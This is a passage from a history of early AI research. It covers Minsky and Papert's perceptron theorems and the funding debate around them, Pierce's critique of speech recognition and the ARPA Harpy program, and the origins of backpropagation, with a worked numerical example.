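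A second layer removes most of this difficulty. In the same paper, Minsky and Papert gave a solution with one hidden unit per point. The first unit fires if more than zero points are black, the second if more than one is, the third if more than two are, and so on. Their output weights alternate between +1 and −1. With two points, this is the exclusive-or network above. The solution is consistent with the theorem because every hidden unit takes input from every point. But a picture of 400 points needs only 400 simple hidden units, and no weight is larger than 1.

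### Connectedness

For a vision machine, telling whether a figure is all in one piece, which Minsky and Papert called connectedness, is more useful than telling whether the number of dots is odd or even. They proved that connectedness has no fixed order, meaning that the larger the picture, the more points at least one of the tests has to cover.

They also gave a short proof for perceptrons whose tests are each confined to a small area. It uses a figure with three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both strokes join it to the top bar, the bottom bar is loose and the figure is in two pieces. Moving only the left stroke or only the right stroke down joins all three bars. Moving both down leaves the top bar loose.

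Moving the left stroke must raise the perceptron's total above the threshold, and so must moving the right one. If the bars are long enough, no test covers both ends, so moving both strokes raises the total by the sum of the two increases. The perceptron then wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same argument as the exclusive-or proof, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

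Tests that can look at widely scattered points require a different argument, and David Huffman suggested one that uses the parity theorem. One can draw a figure with switches in it that is in one piece only if an even number of them are on. A perceptron that recognized connectedness could then compute the parity of the switches, so at least one of its tests would have to take in all of them. Larger pictures have room for more switches, so they would require tests that take in more of the picture's points.

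A perceptron that works on small pictures may fail when someone builds a bigger version. Minsky and Papert considered a picture of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges meet, and found that recognizing whether a figure is connected would take tests that each cover many hundreds of points. There are so many possible tests of that size that a random selection, like Rosenblatt's, would be very unlikely to include the right ones. They saw no value in experiments that "pay no attention to limiting factors" that appear once a small model grows to a usable size.

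An ordinary computer program does not have this limitation. It can scan the picture and trace the edges of what it finds while storing only two positions. By the bound in the 1967 paper, this takes about 27 bits of memory for a picture of 10,000 points.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review, quoted by Olazaran, that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. The cover of *Perceptrons* has two patterns, one connected and one not, and it is almost impossible to tell which is which just by looking. Since Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, Block thought these failures did not count against the machine. This defends the perceptron well as a model of quick visual impressions but poorly as a general thinking machine, because a person can find the answer by tracing the lines with a finger. A better reason for caution about the theorems is that they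 only rule out perceptrons that are right about every possible figure. A perceptron that is right about most of the figures people care about might need much smaller tests.

Rosenblatt already knew about the difficulty. In 1962 he listed fifteen unsolved problems and called two of them, separating a figure from its background and recognizing spatial relations, "the most baffling impediments" to progress toward abstract thinking. He had also written that his simplest perceptrons judged figures by how much they overlapped on the grid, so one trained on a square on the left would not recognize a square on the right. Minsky and Papert proved how serious such limits were.

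### The judgment about more layers

All of these theorems apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert briefly discussed machines with several. They praised the one-layer perceptron for its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity as a form of parallel computation, but saw "no reason to suppose that any of these virtues carry over". They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They suggested that researchers might discover "some powerful convergence theorem", or else some deep reason why nobody could find a good one.

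They labeled this a conjecture. Their methods stopped working at the second layer. In the 1967 paper they had examined the simplest two-layer machines, which they named after the Italian researcher A. Gamba, and admitted that "we do not understand them very well". Order was no longer a useful measure, because a hidden unit can take the whole picture as input. They had averaged weights in the parity proof, but could not find a way to do the same inside the hidden units.

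Minsky and Papert had some reasons for pessimism. They conjectured that a two-layer machine for connectedness would need nearly as many hidden units as there are closed curves in the picture. They also pointed out that a picture of *n* points allows 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> different yes-or-no problems, and small networks can solve only a tiny fraction of them. The same is true of computer programs, which are still useful because the problems programmers care about are not typical. Their own solution for parity was evidence against pessimism, since one extra layer had made their hardest problem easy.

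The strongest evidence for the conjecture was practical. Capable people had been trying for years to train networks with several adjustable layers, and nobody had found a good way to do it. But this was mainly evidence that success was not close. The theorems firmly support a claim about one method, the single layer with limited tests. Minsky and Papert relied on intuition when they extended that claim to a much larger family of machines in their "sterile" judgment. They still expected to achieve machine intelligence, but by other means.

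### Whether the book killed the field

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, mostly in the United States in the autumn of 1989, and found that perceptron research was already in crisis by 1965 or 1966, before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. An Open University course gives the more usual account, saying that the book "is often credited with bringing an end to the generous funding" of perceptrons.

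The book's main ideas were not new by 1969 either. Minsky had argued in print in 1961 that randomly connected perceptrons could probably never recognize "the class of figures having two separated parts", which is the connectedness problem. Papert came to MIT in 1963, and the two began working out a full theory. Olazaran reports that many of their arguments were well known by the mid-1960s. The parity and connectedness theorems appeared in the 1967 paper. The book took so long to publish partly because they kept finding unresolved questions. It took them many months just to prove their intuition about connectedness.

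By then two of the three main American groups had given up. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and his students had built networks from units much like Rosenblatt's, with a different learning rule that reduced the average squared error. They also tried to train networks with two adjustable layers. In a one-layer network, an error shows directly which way each weight should move, but with two layers it does not show what the hidden units should have done. Widrow's group therefore looked for the hidden units that would take the least adjustment to correct the output, changed those, and changed the second layer only if that failed. This worked in small experiments, but Widrow told Olazaran that they never found a general rule despite repeated attempts.

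Widrow left neural networks but found another use for his group's learning rule. Around 1965 the group began using it in radio antennas that adapt to block interference, and it worked very well. Engineers at Bell Laboratories later used it to clean up signals and cancel echoes on telephone lines. Widrow told Olazaran that even the cheapest modems contained, in effect, a neural network with one neuron.

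The second group was at the Stanford Research Institute, where Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson worked on a machine called Minos. Nilsson wrote in 1965 that no one knew an efficient way to train all the weights in a layered machine. Rosen later said that everybody was aware of the problem, which he called "most critical". The money for Minos ran out in 1966, and the group turned to Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them the programming language LISP.

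Rosenblatt continued his research at Cornell, where he worked on a large perceptron called Tobermory, after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. It was meant to see a mouse run across the room, hear it squeak and announce what the animal was. But he could not get the money he wanted. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, made grants of about $40,000 to $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. ARPA, which backed symbolic AI, could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars on a project. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums "well before" the book came out, and thought this was because Rosenblatt was not offering a large practical benefit.

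Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's biology division, gave a different account at a memorial tribute after Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. He said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently, but had then lost the funding because of the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that military research must have direct military relevance. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though O'Brien may have been counting grants for Rosenblatt's other work, such as his research on memory in rats. Neither man blamed the book for the lost funding.

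More money might not have rescued the perceptron. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. A bigger machine also would not have solved the problem of training several layers, as Rosenblatt had recognized in calling for theoretical work on it.

Despite the timing, Minsky and Papert may still have had some influence. Minsky had been attacking perceptrons in public for a decade and had consulted for Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". The group then needed a year and a half to two years to persuade ARPA to fund its robot project, partly because some of the people it had to convince disliked perceptrons. The book probably also made a comeback harder, because many people took its theorems about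 single-layer networks as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, recalled "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert.

Minsky gave two accounts of how perceptron research declined. In 1981 he told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too thorough and left nothing for students to do. But he told Olazaran that the perceptron project was already "really dead" when the Stanford Research Institute switched to LISP in the mid-1960s. The second account fits the dates better.

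The interviews have their own weakness, because people were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, after neural networks had come back into fashion. Widrow, for example, called the book's results "pretty much irrelevant" because his group had been working with much more sophisticated networks. His group had designed such networks, but by his own account it could not train them.

Olazaran concludes that the book was the last push in a controversy the critics were already winning, and the evidence supports him. He also argues that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was "necessarily compelling", and that they won because they had stronger allies, such as ARPA and the digital computer. His argument seems right about the "sterile" judgment, which readers could reasonably have rejected. It is much less convincing about the theorems. People could disagree about how much parity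 and connectedness mattered, but not about whether a one-layer perceptron with small tests could compute them.

### Papert's account of the motives

In a 1988 essay, *One AI or Many?*, written when neural networks were popular again, Papert retold the standard story as a version of Snow White. Symbolic AI is jealous of her sister, neural networks, and wants the fortune of "Lord DARPA", as the Pentagon agency was by then called. She sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to bring back her sister's heart. Papert makes it a pig's heart because the book dealt only with one-layer perceptrons.

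Papert admitted that "there was some hostility" behind the research. He wrote that part of the drive came from seeing money and effort wasted on misleading attempts to put neural networks to practical use. Minsky likewise told Olazaran that researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although they did not seem to be getting anywhere. Both men had an interest in where the money went, because ARPA helped fund their own research, including the 1967 paper.

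But Papert insisted most of the motivation was intellectual. He and Minsky wanted to study particular tasks to learn what neural networks were good for, rather than ask whether they were good in general. He said more than half of the book consists of findings in the perceptron's favor. He thought AI researchers misread it because they were looking for a single mechanism that would explain all intelligence, so they treated any limit on a mechanism as a reason to discard it.

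The book partly supports him. Its results on convexity and other shapes are real discoveries about what perceptrons can do, and Minsky and Papert wrote in the introduction that the "solemn experts" who complained about exaggerated claims in the early days were more wrong than the enthusiasts. They also denied that they were against machines that learn. But in the same introduction they dismissed most of the existing writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value" and described a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception about perceptrons. Readers who thought Minsky and Papert wanted perceptron research to stop had some grounds for it in the text.

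Papert remained skeptical of the revival of neural networks. By 1988 other researchers had trained a network with a hidden layer to compute exclusive-or, but he pointed out that it had taken 2,232 repetitions to learn a task with four possible inputs.

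## The case against speech recognition and the end of the ARPA program

In October 1969, the year *Perceptrons* came out, the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* published a three-page letter by John Pierce titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" Pierce had chaired ALPAC and was a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, where he had supervised the team that developed the transistor. He was blunter than ALPAC or Minsky and Papert had been, though he had no experiments like ALPAC's or proofs like Minsky and Papert's.

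### Pierce's argument

*Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's obituary of the speech researcher, quotes Pierce's letter at length. Pierce first argued that speech recognition was "attractive to money". He compared its appeal to that of moon flights, cancer cures and plans to make gasoline from water or collect gold from the ocean. Nobody, he wrote, attracts careless money by offering to make soap 10 percent cheaper. He thought that glamour blinded the researchers as much as their sponsors.

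This is weak evidence that the research would fail, but a better reason not to treat generous funding as a sign that a field is promising. Exciting goals attract money whether or not anyone can reach them, and one such goal, landing on the moon, had been reached by the time the letter appeared.

Pierce also criticized how people in the field worked. Most of them, he wrote, behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In his account, they had an inspiration or borrowed some untested rules, then built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons. They spent a lot of money and time without gaining any firm knowledge. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. For example, if one group reports 90 percent accuracy on ten words from one speaker, and another reports 70 percent on fifty words from three speakers, nobody can tell which method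 is better or which part of either one helped. Pierce's criticism would be fair even if the goal were achievable.

Pierce's main technical argument was that spoken English is generally not recognizable sound by sound or word by word. People follow speech because they have a sense of what a conversation is about and can guess the rest. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) gives one of his examples, a noisy train on which native English speakers can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Pierce concluded that a "general phonetic typewriter", a machine that would type whatever anyone said to it, was "simply impossible" unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's.

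Pierce's argument resembles Bar-Hillel's about the box in the pen, and it has a similar gap. He had good grounds for saying that the sounds alone are not enough, and a machine evidently needed some information about what people are likely to say, but he did not show that it needed as much as a person has. A table of sound sequences, which is nothing like a native speaker's intelligence, had doubled Denes and Fry's score for whole words.

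He left open whether more limited machines might be worth building. He estimated that the best ones were about 95 percent accurate with small vocabularies and few speakers, and saw no economically sound use for them. Keyboards, punched cards and screens already worked well, and he said talking to a computer was like controlling a car with reins and calls meant for horses.

The abstract of Pierce's letter, reproduced in slides from the IEEE (2021), is mostly about the near term. It describes general-purpose recognition as seeming "far away" and special-purpose recognition as "severely limited". In the letter itself, Pierce also claimed that recognizing one sound or word after another would not work and that the available machines were not worth having. His most sweeping claim, about the phonetic typewriter, was that speech recognition would not succeed until machines had something close to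 human intelligence.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, drafted a reply at the end of November 1969. He said he was answering more out of respect for Pierce's position in the research establishment than for his arguments. McCarthy also had an interest in the matter, since ARPA was paying for speech research at Stanford, including a doctoral thesis by Vicens (1969), *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer*.

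McCarthy answered Pierce's points in order. He said that no reply was possible to the remarks about glamour and deceit, because Pierce had given no arguments. Pierce had also suspected that some researchers wanted a computer to play Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. McCarthy agreed with Pierce that a program that understands nothing can fool some people.

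McCarthy answered that talking to computers could bring a large gain, because most people speak four to ten times as fast as they type. Later research gave him some support. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) records a talk by Bill Woods of the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) about an experiment in which pairs of people solved problems together. Some pairs could talk, and others could only write or type. Every arrangement that included speech was faster than any that did not. The gain from talking to a 1970s computer would surely have been smaller than the gain from talking to another person, but the result makes the comparison with reins look poor.

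McCarthy conceded part of the argument about native speakers. Speech often leaves out sounds that it is supposed to contain, he agreed, and writing down what someone said in standard English often requires understanding it. But he gave four reasons why this might matter less than Pierce thought:

- Nobody yet knew how much spoken English a machine could transcribe from sounds and grammar alone.
- A rough transcription of the sounds might still be readable by people, or useful to another program.
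- When a person is talking to a computer about a particular task, the program may have all the information that determines which messages make sense.
- Research on the meaning of English was advancing, though even more slowly than speech recognition, and researchers could join the two later.

The third is the best of these, because it does not depend on future progress in understanding language. A program playing chess has the positions of the pieces, so it can rule out most of what a person might seem to have said. Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes Hearsay-I, a system built by his group at Carnegie Mellon University that did this in 1972. It listened to spoken chess moves and used the position on the board to reject meaningless interpretations. It got 7 percent of the words wrong in chess, compared with an average of 45 percent over a wide range of tasks.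 The group had also trained it carefully for chess, so the board does not explain the whole difference.

McCarthy's answer to Pierce's complaint about mad inventors was weaker. He said that most people in the field were seriously learning about speech, but admitted that he had not conducted a survey. He also conceded much of what Pierce had said by granting that experimental results were often obscure, that this was often the experimenter's fault, and that computer science had not yet worked out what a good experiment was.

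McCarthy gave better figures, reporting that a program running on a PDP-10 computer could recognize 100 words in real time with 95 percent accuracy. He did not consider this good enough, but he thought useful results might come with computers ten times as powerful, a few years of improvement in the programs, and a display that showed the user the words the program had recognized. Even then, he forecast only limited uses, such as giving commands to a shared computer.

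Eight years later, Pierce's view that speech recognizers had no sound use looked weaker. Breaux, Curran and Huff (1977), in *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application*, print a speech in which Commander Mike Curran of the Navy described a growing number of companies making voice recognizers for very specific markets. This does not show that the products paid for themselves, but customers had evidently found uses for them.

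McCarthy agreed that researchers should ask themselves Pierce's questions, such as what they could expect to accomplish, but he did not believe that Pierce was really addressing them. He wrote that Pierce had already shut down the speech recognition work at Bell Laboratories, and that the style of the letter suggested it was aimed at funders. He called the ALPAC report a "hatchet job" based on a study only slightly more scientific than the letter.

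The draft still has blanks for Pierce's job title and the name of his committee, and McCarthy apparently never published it. The journal did print "Evaluating Speech Recognition Work," a letter by the speech researcher Wayne Lea.

### The halt at Bell Laboratories

Bell Laboratories had built the best-known digit recognizer of the 1950s. According to Furui, Pierce's letter led to the conclusion that speech recognition research was pointless, and the laboratory stopped it. Work resumed several years later, when the researcher Itakura arrived on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

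McCarthy's draft suggests the letter did not have to persuade anyone at Bell. Only weeks after the letter came out, McCarthy described the work there as already dead. Pierce was senior enough to stop it himself, so the halt is little evidence of how convincing other people found his argument.

The letter's effect outside Bell is harder to judge. Liberman writes that it was even more devastating than the ALPAC report, and that the two together halted most American research on translation and speech recognition. He says that in the decade after 1972, most American researchers either stayed out of the field or worked on very limited problems, such as recognizing single words from one speaker. His account leaves out the groups that ARPA was paying to work on whole sentences until 1976. Lea, in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*, says more moderately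 that the letter left the field in a "defensive posture".

### ARPA's targets

Less than two years after the letter, ARPA began the first large program on understanding spoken sentences. Lawrence Roberts, who directed the agency's computing office, started it against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce had chaired, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999). Roberts recalled Pierce saying it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech. If Roberts remembered correctly, Pierce had by then dropped the condition about a native speaker's intelligence.

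Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. He took the idea to a study group led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, whose members included Reddy, Woods and the speech scientist Dennis Klatt. Woods recalled at the 1975 workshop that the group talked for a couple of days and answered that it could not be done in three years, but that there was a good chance with five years and more reasonable objectives.

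KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, reproduces many of the specifications from the group's 1971 report. The table compares them with the 1976 results of Harpy, Carnegie Mellon's best system.

| | Original request | Target for 1976 | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Anyone | Many cooperative speakers of General American | Three men and two women |
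| Sound | Telephone | Good microphone in a quiet room | Close-talking microphone in a computer terminal room |
| Adjustment to each speaker | – | Slight | 20 to 30 training sentences |
| Semantic error | – | Under 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Computing per second of speech | – | About 300 million instructions | About 28 million instructions |

A semantic error is a mistake that would make the machine do the wrong thing. Confusing "a" with "the" in a request for documents is usually not a semantic error. The target also allowed a highly artificial grammar and a single narrow task, the situation McCarthy had described in his third reason.

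The study group also answered the complaint about experiences and experiments. It wanted different groups to test their systems on good, publicly available recordings, because otherwise nobody could understand their claims. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, BBN, and the System Development Corporation (SDC), which worked with the Stanford Research Institute.

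Early in the program, researchers tested Pierce's idea that the sounds alone are not enough to recognize speech. According to Woods, they asked people to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, pictures of the energy at each frequency over time. The readers were wrong about 25 percent of the time when they looked through a small window and had no help from grammar or meaning, even though they could name several candidates for each sound. In a second experiment, a computer listed the vocabulary words that fitted a reader's partial description, and the reader worked out which of them made sense together. The readers identified 96 percent of the words this way, and nearly all the remaining errors were confusions of "a" and "the".

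Pierce was right that the sounds of speech are ambiguous, but a known vocabulary and a sense of which sentences were plausible resolved most of the ambiguity. The experiment could not show that a machine would do the same, because people had judged which sentences were plausible.

### How Harpy searched for a sentence

Harpy's builders, Bruce Lowerre and Reddy, avoided the need for judgment by listing in advance everything a user was allowed to say. They started with a grammar for requests to a document retrieval system, replaced each word with its possible pronunciations, and added rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A computer compiled this into one large network. Each path was one way of pronouncing one allowed sentence, so Harpy recognized a sentence by finding the path that best fitted the sound.

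Harpy cut each utterance into short segments and compared each segment with stored patterns of that speaker's speech sounds. It moved through the network from left to right, extending each promising path by one step and adding to its score. After each segment, it kept only the best path and those with scores close to it, a method called beam search.

Suppose after the first few segments the path for "which" has a score of 90, "what" has 85 and "list" has 20. Harpy drops "list" and every sentence that begins with it, but keeps the other two. If the next sounds fit "what papers" better than anything that can follow "which", the path for "what" overtakes the path for "which". Harpy does not have to start again, as a program that had kept only "which" would.

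The drawback is that Harpy can lose the right answer. If a cough obscures the first word and the correct path falls too far behind the others, Harpy can't recover it later in the sentence. Harpy also has no path for a sentence outside its grammar, however ordinary, so at best it can find an allowed sentence that sounds similar.

The network came from Dragon, an earlier system James Baker built at Carnegie Mellon. Dragon used a hidden Markov model, a probabilistic method that later became central to the field, and it examined every path. This guaranteed that it found the best-scoring one but made it five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I. Lowerre and Reddy kept the network, left out Dragon's probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and searched only the promising paths.

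### The results

Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Harpy on 8 September 1976. It recognized 91 percent of the sentences exactly and misunderstood about 5 percent, so nearly half of its mistakes did not affect the meaning. In a separate test on strings of digits, it got 2 percent of the words wrong. With general sound patterns instead of ones fitted to each speaker, the error rate rose to 7 percent across 20 speakers, and to as much as 11 percent over the telephone.

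Carnegie Mellon's other entry, Hearsay-II, had a more ambitious design. Separate programs for sounds, words, grammar and meaning posted their guesses to a shared store called a blackboard, where other programs could build on or contradict them. Its designers wanted it to handle sentences that did not fit a fixed grammar. Its semantic error rate was 16 percent with the same simple grammar as Harpy and 26 percent with a more complex one. Reddy described its accuracy as similar to Harpy's, but it made three times as many serious mistakes. It also ran 2 to 20 times slower.

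The systems from BBN and SDC also missed the target. Lea, who visited the laboratories in 1977 to review the program for ARPA and the armed services, thought this was partly because BBN and SDC had tried to handle a large part of ordinary English. They had too little time left to test their systems and narrow them down. The National Research Council's history says the SDC system was never tested at all, though Lea credited it with some success.

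Klatt reviewed the program in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in 1977 and named Harpy the best system. Frederick Jelinek, who had led IBM's rival speech group, disagreed in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), calling Dragon "clearly the best" of the recognizers and Harpy only the best of those that used other methods.

The measurements support Klatt. Dragon got an average of 51 percent of sentences wrong over a variety of tasks in 1974, and Baker had left for IBM before the final tests. Harpy was tested on a different task in 1976, so the figures are not directly comparable, but there is no good evidence that Dragon was more accurate. Jelinek was probably thinking of the methods. He had hired Baker, and his own group had built its work on the same kind of model. His answer is easy to defend as a judgment of which system had the more important ideas.

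He misremembered some details of the program. He describes its task as "Resource Management" and prints sample sentences about ships and submarines. That task belongs to a later program, whereas Harpy's users asked for documents.

### Why ARPA did not continue

ARPA asked for specific results within five years, and one of its contractors delivered them. Reddy called this one of the few five-year predictions in artificial intelligence to come true on time and within budget. ARPA nevertheless ended the program without paying for the second five years. According to the National Research Council, some researchers, including managers at ARPA, believed the program had failed.

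One reason was that Harpy met the speed target only on a hypothetical computer. The study group had assumed a machine that could carry out 100 million instructions a second, on which Harpy would have been faster than the speaker. The computer it actually ran on managed about 350,000. Harpy took 80 times as long as the speech itself, so a user who spoke for three seconds had to wait four minutes. Carnegie Mellon estimated that each sentence cost about $5 to process. This was a fair objection to using Harpy in 1976, but it didn't justify ending the research, since computers were expected to get faster.

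The grammar was a more serious limitation, because it permitted only some of the 1,011 words in the vocabulary at any point in a sentence. Harpy could do well by choosing among a few possibilities, and it was unclear whether the method would work on freer speech. Hearsay-II's errors had risen sharply with a more complex grammar. Reddy acknowledged that Harpy's network needed a lot of memory and would not easily extend to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, the size Roberts had wanted to start with, but he thought better use of storage could overcome this.

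Researchers needed to measure how hard a task was to know how much the grammar helped, but they could not agree on a measure. The ARPA groups used the average branching factor, the average number of words that can come next. Jelinek calls this a "false measure", and it can overstate a task's difficulty. Suppose that every sentence has two words, with one choice for the first and 99 for the second. The average is 50, which would make the task as hard as choosing among 50 words twice, or among 2,500 sentences. But there are only 99 possible sentences, so the task is about as hard as one with ten choices for each word.

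The program had also not solved the problem of how to compare systems. The study group had asked for shared data, but the National Research Council reports that nobody had worked out the full details of the tests at the start. When Lea reviewed the results, he wrote that future systems should be tested on a common task, or at least that researchers needed a way to decide whether 50 percent on a hard task was better than 95 percent on an easy one. KubeDojo presents the 1976 tests as a clear comparison between the contractors, but Lea was closer to the events and would have had little reason to complain if the comparison had been clear. Pierce had made the same criticism of the field in 1969, and it still partly applied after the program had spent $15 million.

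This helps explain why Harpy's success did not win over the doubters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because funding was in doubt before Harpy was ready. At the workshop in November 1975, ten months before the demonstration, Major David Carlstrom of ARPA told the researchers that funding was "reaching a very strained point". He expected the program to end in another year and said it would probably be hard for ARPA to keep spending at the same level. Yet he was positive about the research. He said that the field was reaching a milestone, that researchers could now demonstrate things that had not been realistic before, and that ARPA very much wanted to keep the technology moving.

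The program was planned to last five years, so its ending is not surprising. But Carlstrom's remarks make it unlikely that ARPA was waiting for the test results to decide whether to spend another $15 million. Pressure to show military value probably contributed to the decision. After the Mansfield Amendment, which one of Rosenblatt's colleagues had blamed for his loss of funding, ARPA's managers had to justify artificial intelligence research by its immediate use to the military. A machine that took minutes to answer a request for documents had little immediate military use.

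J. C. R. Licklider, a former head of the computing office who had served on the study group, said that the program had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a conspicuously good device to show people. His explanation fits most of the evidence. Many thought that speech understanding was a bit ahead of its time, which is a judgment about the near term and much milder than Pierce's.

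Curran told the 1977 workshop that more than a dozen government agencies were supporting work on voice systems, and that total spending by government and industry was rising despite the end of the ARPA program. But the money was moving from basic research to product development. This shift helped work on recognizing a few isolated words, which was close enough to a product, but not work on continuous speech with a large vocabulary. ARPA did not return to speech recognition on a large scale until 1984.

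## How neural networks recovered

Backpropagation made it possible to train networks with several adjustable layers, which Widrow's and Rosen's groups could not do in the 1960s. It calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, even a weight several layers from the output, so a computer can correct all the weights at once. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method widely known.

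### Smooth units

Rosenblatt's and Widrow's units had hard thresholds, so a tiny change in one weight usually made no difference to the output and occasionally flipped it. Testing small changes therefore gave almost no information about which way to move a weight.

Rumelhart and his colleagues used a unit whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

*y* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *x* is the unit's total input and *y* is its output. A total of −4 gives an output of about 0.02, 0 gives 0.5, and 4 gives about 0.98. The threshold becomes one more weight, the bias, on an extra input that is always 1.

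Any small change in a weight now changes the output a little. The slope, or how fast the output *y* rises with the total, equals *y*(1 − *y*). It is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as the output approaches 0 or 1. Units with outputs near 0.5 therefore change the most during learning.

Terrence Sejnowski, who built one of the first well-known applications, told Olazaran that replacing the step with a curve looked like a very small change but was mathematically "like night to day". Widrow wrote in 1990 that the idea had never occurred to neural network researchers in the 1960s.

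### One correction, worked through

*Learning Internal Representations* (Rumelhart, 1986) includes a network for exclusive-or with a single hidden unit. The output unit receives both inputs directly, plus the hidden unit's signal as a third input. If the hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, it can cancel their effect on the output. Minsky and Papert had also solved the problem by adding a test for whether both inputs were on, but a person had to supply that test. With backpropagation, the hidden unit starts with arbitrary weights and has to learn what to detect.

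Suppose the network starts with the weights in the "before" column below. Both inputs are on, so the right answer is 0.

In the forward pass, the hidden unit's total is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0, so its output is 0.5. The output unit's total is 0.4 + 0.3 − (1 × 0.5) − 0.2 = 0, so the network's output is also 0.5.

The error is *E* = ½(*y* − *d*)<sup>2</sup>, where *d* is the desired output. Here *E* = ½ × 0.5<sup>2</sup> = 0.125.

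The backward pass calculates how much each weight affects the error. A weight affects a unit's total, the total affects the unit's output, and the output affects the error. Under the chain rule of calculus, the weight's effect on the error is the product of these three effects.

- If the output rises slightly, the error rises by *y* − *d* = 0.5 times as much.
- If the output unit's total rises slightly, its output rises by 0.25 times as much. The error therefore rises by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 times the change in the total.
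- To get the effect of each weight leading into the output unit, multiply 0.125 by the signal that the weight carried. The result is 0.125 for the two inputs and the bias, which all carried 1, and 0.0625 for the hidden unit, which sent 0.5.
- The hidden unit has no desired output of its own, so its share of the blame comes back through the weight that connects it to the output unit. That weight is −1, which gives 0.125 × −1 = −0.125. Multiplying by the hidden unit's own slope of 0.25 gives about −0.031. The minus sign means that a more active hidden unit would have made the error smaller.

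**Update.** Each weight moves against its effect on the error:

Δ*w* = −*ε* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

where ∂*E*/∂*w* is the effect just calculated and *ε* is the step size, here 1.

| Weight | Before | Effect on error | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden | 0.6 | −0.031 | 0.631 |
| Input 2 to hidden | 0.4 | −0.031 | 0.431 |
| Hidden bias | −1 | −0.031 | −0.969 |
| Input 1 to output | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.275 |
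| Input 2 to output | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Hidden to output | −1 | 0.063 | −1.063 |
| Output bias | −0.2 | 0.125 | −0.325 |

With the new weights, the network's output drops from 0.5 to 0.39 and the error from 0.125 to 0.078. The hidden unit also becomes slightly more active when both inputs are on, which is the behavior it has to learn.

The same correction makes the answer worse for another example, the one where only the first input is on. That answer should be 1, but it falls from 0.45 to 0.38. Training therefore has to go through all the examples many times. In their experiments, Rumelhart and his colleagues added up the corrections from all the examples before changing any weight. They also sped up learning by adding a fraction of the previous change to each new one, a technique now called momentum.

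Backpropagation is efficient because the backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward pass. The obvious alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and check whether the error has fallen. With that approach, a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs to correct all its weights once.

### Who found it

Rosenblatt had the name and part of the idea for backpropagation. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* he described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" that started from the errors of the output units and worked back toward the sensors, but he had no theory of how well it would work.

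The mathematics of backpropagation came from other fields. Control engineers were using similar calculations by the 1960s. Yann LeCun, who developed his own version of backpropagation in France in 1985, thought one could credit it to the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a master's student at the University of Helsinki, published a general method that works backward from the end of a long calculation to find how each step affects the result. Linnainmaa wanted to track rounding errors and did not apply the method to neural networks.

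Paul Werbos did see the connection, as a doctoral student at Harvard. He told Olazaran that he visited Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and said that smooth units would overturn the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, but that Minsky was not interested. Minsky remembered that Werbos had thought of the idea, and said he had thought it impractical because it learned slowly and such methods usually got stuck.

Werbos recalled that a Harvard scientist then told him the method was clear and would work but was not enough for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis instead used the method to forecast nationalism and social communication, with only some comments on neural networks. In 1981 he proposed a neural network project to an official named Charles Smith, who turned him down and later helped fund the group that included Rumelhart.

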